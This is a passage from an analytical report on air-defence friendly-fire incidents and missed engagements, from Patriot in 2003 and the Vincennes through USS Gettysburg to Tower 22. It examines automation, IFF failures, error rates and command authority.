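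Hawley had warned about this use of automation in an unpublished 1992 paper, so the 2007 explanation also supports Hawley's earlier position. But other evidence confirms there were warnings. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a military evaluation in March 2000, and that an exercise in April 2002 included more unintended engagements, all simulated. In the U.S. Army's internal information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), officers acknowledged that Patriot units in different countries hadn't told each other about the anomalies they were seeing.

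In Kuwait before the invasion, Riggs watched false missile tracks appear on one battalion's screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers there said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. Riggs also saw an officer report the false tracks to higher command every day. The Army therefore had evidence about Patriot's reliability but didn't pass it on to the crews who needed it. Information of this kind helped participants in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

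### Three error rates from the same two shots

Hawley's figure for the error rate is 18%, because two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units were against friendly aircraft. Other denominators give very different rates:

| Out of | Friendly aircraft shot down |
|---|---|
| 11 engagements by American units | 2, or 18% |
| 41,000 coalition sorties | 2, or 1 in 20,500 |
| About 2.5 million chances to observe a sortie | 2, or about 1 in 1.2 million |

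The last figure assumes that each of about 60 Patriot units had one chance to observe every sortie. Not every unit was in range of every flight, but a radar also observes the same aircraft many times. The Defense Science Board likewise estimated that there were millions of observations.

A commander deciding how far to trust a decision to fire needs the first rate, a pilot assessing the risk of a flight needs the second, and an engineer setting a limit on false alarms needs something like the third. As the earlier base-rate calculation showed, a system can identify almost every aircraft correctly and still have a high share of mistaken shots. The 18% figure is very imprecise because it comes from only 11 engagements. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%, and even that assumes the engagements were independent. They were not independent, because commanders had changed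 the procedure between the two shootdowns.

The Board put the ratio of friendly to enemy aircraft and missiles at 4,000 to 1, although 41,000 flights divided by nine engagements is about 4,600. The ratio also leaves out the Iraqi missiles that were not engaged. The Army's history counted at least 23 missiles fired in total, which would make the ratio about 1,800 to 1. On either count, friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles.

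Patriot's success rate also depends on which missiles are counted. The Board found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight certain successes and one probable one. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists all nine as destroyed. Patriot didn't engage another 14 Iraqi missiles. According to the Arms Control Association, four of these were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The Army gave no official reason for the other nine, though its report implied that at least three posed no threat. Patriot engaged nine out of nine missiles if only those that threatened defended areas are counted, or nine out of 18 if all but the four out of range and the one that exploded early are counted. There may have been as many as six missed engagements.

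### Why the Board didn't reject automation

Despite the shootdowns, the Board judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". None of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. The Army told Riggs that the first interception protected an assembly area with 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. Crews had only about 90 seconds to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7 rockets.

The Board also believed that a heavy missile attack would need the automatic design, but it criticized the design as unsuited to a light attack in a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley agrees that some attacks require a high level of automation. A large missile raid could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot or who trusted the machine too little to let it work.

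Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to fight at the edge of space at the start of a nuclear war. In the firing threshold described earlier, F, the loss from hitting a friend, was close to zero for Safeguard because no friendly aircraft could be in the way. Patriot operates much lower, among airliners and returning strike aircraft, where F is large. Its designers copied Safeguard's firing logic into conditions that called for a much higher threshold.

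The Board expected future wars to combine missile and aircraft attacks. Crews might then need automatic fire against missiles just when friendly aircraft were hardest to identify, so choosing a mode to suit the attack would not solve the problem.

### How far automation was to blame

The two shootdowns are evidence of different problems. By the British account, the Patriot system misidentified the Tornado, but the crew had time to decide and launched the interceptor themselves, so a rule requiring human approval would not have prevented the shootdown. In the F/A-18 case, by Hawley's account, the system also fired the interceptor, after a person gave an order meant only as preparation.

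Both incidents had causes besides automation. The British inquiry concluded that a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the attack on the Tornado, and that a delay in firing probably would have too. Better communications or narrower criteria might also have been enough. When removing any one of several causes could have prevented an accident, we can't determine from the accident how much of the blame belongs to each.

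There was also no comparison group, since no similar Patriot force fought the same war in manual mode. Investigators knew far more about the two mistaken shots than about the times crews correctly ignored the computer. There may have been many such times, since Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. People also make such mistakes without an automatic launcher. In March 2026, a piloted Kuwaiti jet was suspected of shooting down three American fighters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

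The tests are better evidence than the war itself that Patriot had a lasting problem. The same kinds of error appeared in 2000 and 2002, with different crews and no enemy, and again after the Army had tried to correct them.

### What changed afterwards

The Air Force first responded to the loss of the F/A-18 by withdrawing the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and requiring its own approval for every shot. According to Trench Art, commanders also barred fully automatic operation and told pilots to use the unencrypted IFF codes. Hawley argues that the order effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to get approval to fire at a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction did no visible harm. The restriction was still in force in 2017.

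For the longer term, the Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The RAF's reviewing commander called for an IFF check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Army announced satellite radios to connect battalions with higher headquarters, and software to better identify and classify tracks.

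The Board also heard briefings on Mode 5, the encrypted code that was to succeed Mode 4. Mode 5 helps only if the crew can see the replies. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that investigators of a 2024 shootdown found missing Mode 5 displays and out-of-date IFF data aboard the cruiser.

In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software intended to correct many of the faults found in 2003. It also tested a larger team at battalion headquarters, which would take over the decision to fire from the two people in each battery's control van. Hawley, who helped evaluate the test, found that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. But the crews were poorly trained, so the test couldn't separate software faults from training faults. Those who requested the software's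 release to units mostly ignored these problems.

By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong. It had increased oversight of firing decisions and was teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, using cases like those of 2003. But training was hardly any longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became experts. Similar incidents continued in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. Hawley gives no rates, so we can't tell whether they had become rarer.

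The 2007 report recommended better design and more demanding training so that people could supervise the machine effectively. Ten years later, Hawley was no longer sure what adequate training would be, and thought it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Hawley had more than 35 years' experience with such systems, but these doubts do not show that the original recommendation failed, because the Army had still not adopted the new kind of training that Hawley's team proposed.

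## Investigations of crews that fired on aircraft they took for attackers

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, crews acted on computer classifications that were probably wrong. Crews can also misidentify aircraft when they classify a track themselves. The three such cases with the fullest official records occurred in 1988, 2020 and 2024. Two losses in 2026 appear similar, but investigators have said little about them publicly.

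| Incident | Who fired | Aircraft lost | Deaths | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian Gulf, 3 July 1988 | US cruiser Vincennes | Iran Air 655 | 290 | Official American investigation |
| Tehran, 8 January 2020 | Iranian missile crew | Ukraine International Airlines 752 | 176 | Official Iranian report, criticised by Canada |
| Red Sea, 22 December 2024 | US cruiser Gettysburg | One F/A-18F | None | Official US Navy investigation, heavily redacted |
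| Kuwait, March 2026 | Kuwaiti forces, reportedly an F/A-18 | Three US F-15Es | None | Early official statement and later press reports |
| Near the Strait of Hormuz, 4 December 2026 | Another US aircraft | One US F-16 | None | Preliminary official finding, investigation continuing |

### Vincennes and the airliner that was climbing

Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai while the cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats nearby. The crew had reasons to fear an air attack. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civil airfield, Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before.

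The aircraft flew towards the ship and didn't answer radio warnings, some of which went out on a military frequency that an airliner can't receive. It had left 27 minutes late, so it didn't match the timetable. An operator reported a military IFF code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Other crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, as an attacking aircraft might.

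The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared these reports with the data the ship's Aegis system had recorded. The airliner had climbed steadily since take-off and was passing about 12,000 feet when Vincennes fired. It was inside a civil air corridor, and the only code Aegis had recorded from it was a civil one. The operator probably picked up the military code from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, having left the IFF equipment set to the airfield's range after the airliner moved on.

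Fogarty's team suggested that crew members who had heard the F-14 report unconsciously made later data fit it. The team called this "scenario fulfillment". Later analysts proposed a further cause. The data network had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received that aircraft's data instead of the airliner's. Crews in the later TADMUS simulations made the same kind of mistake.

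Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds from first hearing of a possible threat to deciding to fire. As captain, Rogers had authority to fire in self-defence, and the regional headquarters agreed to the plan to fire on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first. Rogers intended to fire at 20 nautical miles but waited until the aircraft was about 10 miles away.

In the earlier calculations, waiting helped because each new look was more likely to be right than wrong. Rogers, however, waited while the reports got worse, so the delay made the shot seem better justified. The crew needed a correct reading of height more than extra time. An airliner that reaches 12,000 feet in about seven minutes gains roughly 850 feet every half minute, so two readings half a minute apart would have shown the climb. But the ship's large displays didn't show height, and the small readout that did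 gave no rate of change, so operators had to compare the numbers themselves.

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information the crew supplied. The second conclusion is fair to Rogers, but it leaves largely open whether the crew as a whole could have recognized that the aircraft was not attacking. The captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, had tracked the same aircraft and decided it was no threat.

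### Flight 752 and the misaligned launcher

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops and put its air defences on alert for retaliation. It left its airspace open to airliners. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guard crew near Tehran fired two short-range missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just left the city's main airport for Kyiv.

According to the final report of Iran's Aircraft Accident Investigation Board, published in March 2021, the crew had moved its launcher and failed to realign it, so the directions on its display were wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching Tehran from elsewhere. The operator radioed a description of the target, but the message never reached the coordination centre. Under Iranian procedure, an operator who couldn't reach the centre had no authority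 to fire, but this one fired twice, about half a minute apart.

Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guard's aerospace force, said a few days after the shootdown that the operator had taken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. The timeline in Iran's report gives a longer interval between detection and launch, but less than a minute.

The alignment error explains the wrong direction, but it would not have affected the measured height or speed. The airliner was climbing through several thousand feet, whereas a cruise missile nearing its target normally stays low. Military controllers had also cleared the flight for departure, but the launcher's crew apparently did not know this. Other airliners had taken off safely that morning, so another airliner should have seemed the most likely explanation for an object near the airport.

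A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack. It judged that the operator had probably acted alone on a mistaken belief, but it held senior Iranian officials responsible for leaving the airspace open and for weak control over their missile units. It also complained that Iran had offered little evidence for its explanation. The team had no access to the launcher or its crew, so Iran remains the only source for the account of the misalignment and the lost message.

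Iran's rule was stricter than the American doctrine described earlier, under which a unit that loses contact can still fire within its standing orders. If the operator had obeyed Iran's rule, the airliner would have survived. But the rule would also prevent a launcher from firing whenever an attacker cut its communications, which may be why an operator expecting an attack would be tempted to break it.

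### What Gettysburg's crew expected

The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two American F/A-18s that were about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation a year later. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the firings to too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for crew members speaking up firmly enough to stop a mistake.

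Marine Corps Times, which quotes the full document at length, puts the shots at 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. Zulu (Universal Time) on 21 December, or about 2:25 a.m. on 22 December in the Red Sea. Some accounts, including Defense-Aerospace's, mistakenly give the Zulu time as local time.

The Houthis did attack the strike group that night. The group had carried out its first raid on them in Yemen several hours earlier, and they responded sooner than the Americans expected. A US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)* said that the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air. According to a Business Insider article reposted by Ubirata Online, there was some confusion over whether the attack had ended.

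Gettysburg was responsible for the whole group's air defence, but it had taken no part in planning the raid. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that people in the cruiser's combat information centre didn't understand the raid's timing or the plan for the aircraft to return. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Before the deployment, a shortage of tankers to refuel the ships had also cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days.

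Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to hunt for incoming drones and missiles. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called superiors to object. As the jets came back, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. If that had been true, any fast object approaching the ships would have had to be hostile.

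### How returning jets became unknown tracks

A friendly identity belongs to a track, and the computer can lose it if the track breaks or the supporting data stop arriving. Several faults made this likely on Gettysburg. Link 16 had failed repeatedly in the preceding weeks. That evening it was down for about three hours and came back a little more than two hours before the shots.

The ship's IFF equipment was even less dependable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes crew members who described out-of-date displays, missing Mode 5 replies, and replies that the system didn't match to tracks from other ships' sensors. Navy officials later said the problem affected other warships too. Investigators found the people on watch didn't know the equipment was failing. The Washington Times (2025) traces this partly to a shift change in the combat information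 centre while the jets were returning.

Just before the shots, the cruiser also reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land safely. The radar aircraft overhead might have filled the gap, but it had a fault. The jets therefore appeared as "unknown", and the crew decided they were anti-ship cruise missiles.

A crew that doesn't know its IFF is broken will greatly overestimate how strongly silence suggests that an object is hostile. If enemy missiles never answer and friendly aircraft fail to answer 5% of the time, silence has a likelihood ratio of 20 and raises the chance that the object is hostile from 50% to about 95%, well above the 80% threshold in the earlier example. If the ship's equipment is hiding half of the replies it should display, the ratio falls to about 1.9 and the chance to about 66%. If it is hiding all of them, silence provides no evidence and the chance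 stays at 50%. The crew would see the same blank display in all three cases, so it could have known which calculation to use only from a report of the fault.

### The evidence that didn't reach the captain

Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three cruisers of this type, gave a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it months before the Navy released its findings and relied on unnamed sources, so the details beyond those findings remain unconfirmed. In his account, one operator did receive a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet that the ship later shot down. The radar reduction interrupted the track, and when the jet reappeared, someone labelled it a "vampire", the code word for an incoming anti-ship missile.

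A second operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the report got stuck in the computer system. Eyer says that software faults sometimes held up IFF replies, reports on radar emissions, and the positions that friendly aircraft send over Link 16. The crew might have treated the absence of each as a separate reason for suspicion, when a single piece of software could have caused all three.

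Eyer also says that the ship's missile system automatically sends an IFF query before launch and will not fire at anything that returns a valid Mode 5 reply. If no valid reply gets through, the system allows the shot, so this safeguard was weakest in the same conditions that had made the jets look unknown. According to Eyer, the ships were under orders to destroy anything not positively identified as friendly, which corresponds to weapons free. Even under weapons tight, the crew might have fired, because it had convinced itself that the jets were missiles.

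The official investigation supports the broader claim that better information existed. According to The Washington Times, it found "multiple data points" indicating that the jets were friendly. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes a finding that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the incident. The released material doesn't give the time between the first report of a missile and the launch, so outsiders can't check whether there was enough time.

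### Ninety-two seconds between two shots

The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft. Its crew watched the missile rise from the cruiser and at first assumed it was aimed at a drone. It then turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit.

According to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman's stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025), Gettysburg fired at the second jet 92 seconds after the first shot. The crew of that jet used afterburners to try to outrun the missile and prepared to eject. They saw its motor burn out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them before exploding in the sea. An F/A-18F is about 60 feet long, so the crew's estimate fits the 100 feet that The Aviationist gives.

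Accounts differ on why the second missile missed. *Stress of Houthi Combat Was a Key Factor* (2025) reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact, and The Washington Times says it deactivated. The aircrew said only that it ran out of power and flew past. If someone on the cruiser stopped it, someone there had recognised the mistake within seconds of the second launch.

By then, people outside the cruiser had begun to notice signs of friendly fire. At 11:25, the strike group's legal officer saw "blue tracks", the symbol for friendly forces, on what the group had been treating as a cruise missile. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy's code word for possible friendly fire is "bittersweet", but nobody used it in time to save the first jet.

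Under the Navy's practice of "command by negation", the cruiser could fire without asking, but the strike group's admiral and the battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the admiral, could stop any engagement. Investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off an engagement for almost five minutes after the first report of firing. An order had to arrive within 92 seconds, about a third of that time, to prevent the second shot.

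The investigation concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. This was possible but difficult, because the admiral had only about a minute and a half to learn of the first shot, realise that the target was friendly and get an order through. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire were either ignored or not heard, so a faster order might also have failed.

Gettysburg's crew then targeted a third F/A-18. This time someone on the ship shouted "abort", and the crew didn't fire, according to WHRO. The person who shouted was in the same room as the people preparing the launch and could interrupt them without using a radio circuit.

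### Whom the Navy blamed

Investigators placed most of the blame on the cruiser's captain, Hodges, and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also found fault at all levels of the chain of command, including with crew members who missed warning signs or trusted the ship's technology too much. Investigators acknowledged that Hodges had a poor grasp of the situation and that the team in the combat information centre couldn't correct it. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted responsibility for failing to assess the combined risk of faulty equipment and an inexperienced group.

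The Navy judged Hodges more harshly than Rogers, although both captains fired on bad information from their crews. Fogarty largely considered whether Rogers's decision made sense given what his crew had told him. The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges's decision against the "totality of information" available and expected him to understand and allow for the ship's defects. This stricter standard gives captains a reason to ask about broken equipment before an attack, but it is hard to meet if the crew doesn't know about the fault. Eyer maintains that the Navy had delivered the software without telling the ship's crew about the software's most serious defects.

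The Navy's remedies suggest that it didn't see the captain as the only problem. Officials told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had begun 15 training initiatives. Better IFF displays would directly address the blank screen on Gettysburg, but would do less for a crew like that of Vincennes, which had the correct data but misreported it.

### Kuwait and Hormuz in 2026

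Explanations for the loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait still conflict. On 2 March 2026, US Central Command said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that all six crew members had survived. According to the Iranian news site Tabnak, later reports suggested that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was involved, and images examined by the Washington Post were consistent with this in at least one case.

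The case's lesson about firing early or waiting depends on which account is right. The crew of a ground battery would probably have worked from radar tracks, while a fighter pilot may have been close enough to look. If one pilot shot down all three, that pilot was still mistaken after the first two hits, as Gettysburg's crew was after its first shot. It isn't public how long the shooter had, what IFF indicated or who gave permission, so a firmer conclusion isn't yet possible.

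The F-16 lost on 4 December 2026 came down near the coast of Oman, and an unmanned boat rescued its pilot. Two days later, Central Command said it had preliminarily attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it isn't clear whether anything hit the jet. The pilot might have ejected to escape an approaching missile, as the first crew did in the Red Sea.

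Citing its own air defence data, Iran's military had already said that another F-16 fired the missile, according to Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*. The Iranian news agency Mehr withdrew an earlier claim that Iran had shot the jet down. Central Command has confirmed that the other aircraft was American but hasn't named its type. Its statement, also reported in CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz confirmed* (2026), leaves the cause of the misidentification to a full investigation.

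Central Command said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile launches at shipping and American forces. The pilots, like the crew of Gettysburg, therefore had reason to expect more hostile objects. That expectation is a plausible cause, but the launches would have put pilots on alert whether or not anyone made a mistake.

### Deadlines that depended on the mistake

The crews in these cases felt pressed for time largely because of what they thought they were looking at. A cruise missile a few miles away leaves seconds to decide, but an airliner or a returning fighter requires no such quick decision. Once the Iranian operator had mistaken Flight 752 for a cruise missile, the operator also believed there was no time to check. A wrong classification can therefore keep a crew from taking the time they need to correct it.

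The crew can't ignore such a deadline, because it is real if the classification is right. Gettysburg had faced real cruise missiles that night, and the ship might have been lost if the crew had waited to identify every unknown track before firing. The crew can instead consider how much a particular check would delay the shot. In the earlier example of a missile over the sea, spending 25 seconds on identification early in the engagement raised the risk to the ship by only 0.64 percentage points, while a 14-second delay near the end raised it by 16 points.

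Quick checks of existing information would have exposed some of these mistakes. On Vincennes, someone would have had to compare two altitudes. On Gettysburg, by Eyer's account, an operator who had recognised the jet would have had to say so aloud. For Flight 752, the fastest remedy would have been for Iran to close its airspace hours beforehand, so that an unknown track could not have been an airliner.

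Communications also played a different part in each case. The Iranian crew had lost communications, so nobody could correct it. Gettysburg had working voice circuits, but people didn't hear the warnings or didn't act on them, and its data links failed in a way that wasn't obvious. The crew of Vincennes could talk to its headquarters, which relied on the ship's own mistaken description when it approved the plan to fire. Approval from a distant headquarters adds little protection if it has no separate information about the target.

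Human authority therefore didn't prevent the three documented errors. Rogers had permission to fire, the Iranian operator fired without it, and the admiral overseeing Gettysburg had a veto but didn't use it in time. The third F/A-18 is an important exception because a person stopped the attack on it. That person evidently doubted that the target was a missile and could make the firing team listen.

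A machine would not necessarily have done better. A program that used the recorded height and civil code might well have spared Flight 655. But a program relying on Gettysburg's IFF and Link 16 would have lacked the same replies as the crew, and one connected to the Iranian launcher would have received the same false direction.

### The nights that nobody investigated

Investigators write reports of this kind when a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft. They rarely write one when a crew waits and an unknown track turns out to be friendly, so the reports don't show how often waiting works. They also don't show how often a ship was nearly lost because its crew waited.

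Studying only the cases in which crews fired makes it difficult to judge causes. Investigators found broken IFF, tired operators and fear of attack on Gettysburg, but the ship had sailed with some of these problems for weeks without firing on friendly aircraft. Defense-Aerospace cites an account that the ship's identification systems failed an average of 11 times a day. If that figure is right, a failure was routine and couldn't by itself have made the shootdown likely. To measure how much each fault raised the risk, investigators would also need records from nights when the crew didn't fire.

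The number of known mistakes depends on what becomes public. Central Command's first statement on Gettysburg mentioned only the jet that was shot down. The Navy's findings a year later also included the near miss and the third target. According to the Business Insider article, a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake in February 2024, but the missiles failed to reach it because of a fault in the ship's radar. A list of aircraft lost would omit this incident, although the German crew made the same kind of error as Gettysburg's.

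Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times before the shootdown, according to a chart in the Navy's report, and more than 30 American warships took part in the wider campaign. The low ratio of one friendly aircraft lost to more than 200 attempted attacks is a poor measure of how often crews make such mistakes, because many of those attacks may have involved no decision about an unidentified track. A better measure would compare mistaken shootdowns with all the unknown tracks that crews considered firing at, including those they let pass, but no navy has published that number.

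Hindsight also affects the reports. An investigator who knows that a track was an F/A-18 can easily pick out the data that pointed to one. The crew saw the same data among dozens of other signals, some of which pointed to a missile. A fairer test would show a different crew the recorded displays without revealing the outcome, and mix in recordings of real missile attacks. Investigators could then see whether a crew that recognised the friendly jets would also fire at the missiles in time.

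## Attacks that met no shot, or one too late

Investigators also examine cases in which a crew didn't fire and an attacker killed people. In most of these cases, the crew either didn't see the attacker or didn't think there was anything to decide. The inquiries seldom describe a crew that weighed the evidence and chose to wait.

### USS Stark and the jet that its crew had identified

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, which was patrolling international waters in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 of the crew. The US Navy (2018) has released the findings of its inquiry, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, which trace the attack minute by minute.

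The crew knew what the aircraft was. An American radar plane had been passing on its position for about an hour, and another ship kept reporting that it was an Iraqi jet on a "ship attack profile", the pattern Iraqi pilots flew when hunting merchant ships. At 8:15 p.m. the captain, Glenn Brindel, told the tactical action officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, to watch it closely. Brindel later went to his cabin, and Moncrief was in charge of the ship's defence when the jet approached.

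| Time (p.m.) | Distance of the jet | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8:58 | 70 nautical miles | Stark's own radar picks up the jet |
| 9:02 | Not given | An operator reports that the jet will pass within 4 miles, and its radar briefly locks on to the ship |
| 9:03 | 43 | An operator asks to send a radio warning, and Moncrief answers "No, wait" |
| 9:05 | 32.5 | The jet turns towards the ship, and nobody notices |
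| 9:07 | 22.5 | The jet fires its first missile, and Moncrief notices the turn and sends for the captain |
| 9:08 | About 12 | Stark sends its first warnings, and the jet fires its second missile |
| 9:09 | About 10 | Stark locks a fire-control radar on to the jet, and the first missile hits |

The second missile hit up to 30 seconds after the first. Stark fired nothing at the jet or the missiles, and launched no chaff to draw the missiles away. The technician who operated the Phalanx gun had gone to the toilet at 8:50, and the gun stayed on standby throughout. Nobody was operating the weapons control console. The ship's second-in-command was sitting in its seat and had to get up when an ensign went to take over. A lookout's shout of "missile inbound" reached the combat information centre but not Moncrief.

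The watch had assumed that the jet would fly past, and was preparing to collect data for a routine report. That assumption had some basis. According to a 1988 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, Iraq had flown 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. If each mission carried the same risk, a record of no attacks on American warships in 330 missions would put the chance of one at below about 0.9%, with 95% confidence. That is below the 1.25% firing threshold in the earlier example, even if the only loss from shooting down an Iraqi jet were the interceptor. The risk was higher for a jet that came this close and turned towards the ship, but the attack profile alone didn't justify a shot.

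It did justify getting ready. If manning the consoles, arming the chaff launchers and turning the ship counts as a loss of 0.1 on the same scale, and halves the loss of 100 from an attack, those steps are worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 0.2%. Three days before the attack, the crew of the destroyer USS Coontz had taken similar steps when a Mirage came within 39 miles. They asked the pilot for identification, turned the ship side-on to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards the ship, and perhaps never meant to, but Coontz was ready in case he did.

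By delaying, Stark's crew also lost the chance to use the ship's best weapon. According to the Naval Institute article, its Standard missiles could have been used only against the aircraft, so the crew needed to fire them before the jet turned for home. After that, the ship would have had to rely on chaff and Phalanx. Phalanx might not have worked, because the missiles came in near the edge of its field of fire and the ship never turned.

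False alarms had weakened another defence, the receiver that detects missile radars. Its operator had turned off the audible warning, and later explained that it went off too easily. Accepting many false alarms to avoid missing an attack may lead a crew to silence the alarm and miss one.

### What the inquiry found about the captain's authority

Brindel had permission to fire. The rules of engagement gave a commander the right and the responsibility to protect the unit, and stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Sharp concluded that they allowed Stark to warn the jet and, if it ignored the warning, to defend itself before being hit. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* (1987) reports that Sharp also thought the ship's weapons could have defended it if the crew had used them properly. The Navy let Brindel and Moncrief resign without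 courts-martial.

The Naval Institute article accepts that Brindel had the authority but objects, "Authority, however, does not equal expectation." Iraq was almost an ally at the time, and American commanders in the Gulf worried mainly about mines and political incidents. Shooting down an Iraqi jet by mistake would have caused such an incident. This helps explain why Moncrief might hesitate to fire, but it is a weak excuse for delaying a radio call, which could hardly have provoked anyone.

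The Navy changed its rules of engagement after the attack on the USS Stark. A year later, in the same waters, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for an attacking fighter.

### Tower 22 and the drone that nobody assessed

At about 5:35 a.m. on 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit sleeping quarters at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan near the borders with Syria and Iraq. It killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 other people.

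Officials first said that the defenders had mistaken the attacking drone for an American surveillance drone returning at the same time, according to The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*. About a week later, The Washington Post's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* reported an early military assessment that the attacking drone had flown too low to be detected.

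The Army's investigation supports neither version in full. According to the Washington Post (2025), which obtained part of the report, radar picked up an unknown object approaching from the south at about 5:31. The watch team and the base's powerful camera were following the American drone as it landed, and nobody assessed the new object or ordered people to take cover. Team members told investigators that they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. The American drone therefore mattered mainly as a distraction. The released findings don't indicate that anyone labelled the attacker friendly, though the Army withheld more than half of the report.

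The radar did detect something, so the first failure was that no one tried to identify it. The equipment contributed to this failure, because operators couldn't tell from the base's radars whether an object was a drone. An airman also told The Intercept (2024) that the radar was broken 80% of the time.

Even if the drone had been correctly identified, Tower 22 had no weapon that could shoot it down, only electronic systems that might have disrupted its controls or navigation. Four months earlier, the regional Army command had refused the base's requests for a better radar and for a weapon that could shoot down drones. Only one such weapon was available, and troops in the United States needed it for training. After the strike, the defences of another American base 13 miles away shot down a second drone, so a weapon of that kind might well have helped at Tower 22.

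Authority played a smaller part. An enlisted leader was in charge of the night shift instead of an officer, and investigators found that the team "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The team's most valuable option was to sound the alarm, which needed no engagement authority and would have given people up to four minutes to reach a bunker. A false alarm would have interrupted people's sleep.

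### Langley, where the drones were plain to see

For about two weeks in December 2023, unidentified drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia, where F-22 fighters are based. Rob Wittman, the local congressman, told a hearing that the drones "weren't trying to hide anything", The War Zone reported in *OK To Shoot Down Cartel Drones Flying Over Border*. Wittman said base officials had not received authority to respond. According to CBS News, the Air Force moved some of the F-22s to another base for safety.

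Under American law, forces may not shoot down drones near domestic bases unless the drones pose a threat, while troops overseas have more freedom, according to Fox News' *Mystery drones over US military base had to be from nation-state actors*. Some sensitive sites, such as nuclear bases, have special authority to protect their airspace. In February 2025 General Gregory Guillot, who commanded the defence of North America, asked Congress to extend that authority to every base. Bloomberg Government's *More Power to Shoot Down Drones Over Bases Urged by US General* (2025) reports that only about half of bases had it, and that there had been 350 drone detections at 100 bases in the previous year.

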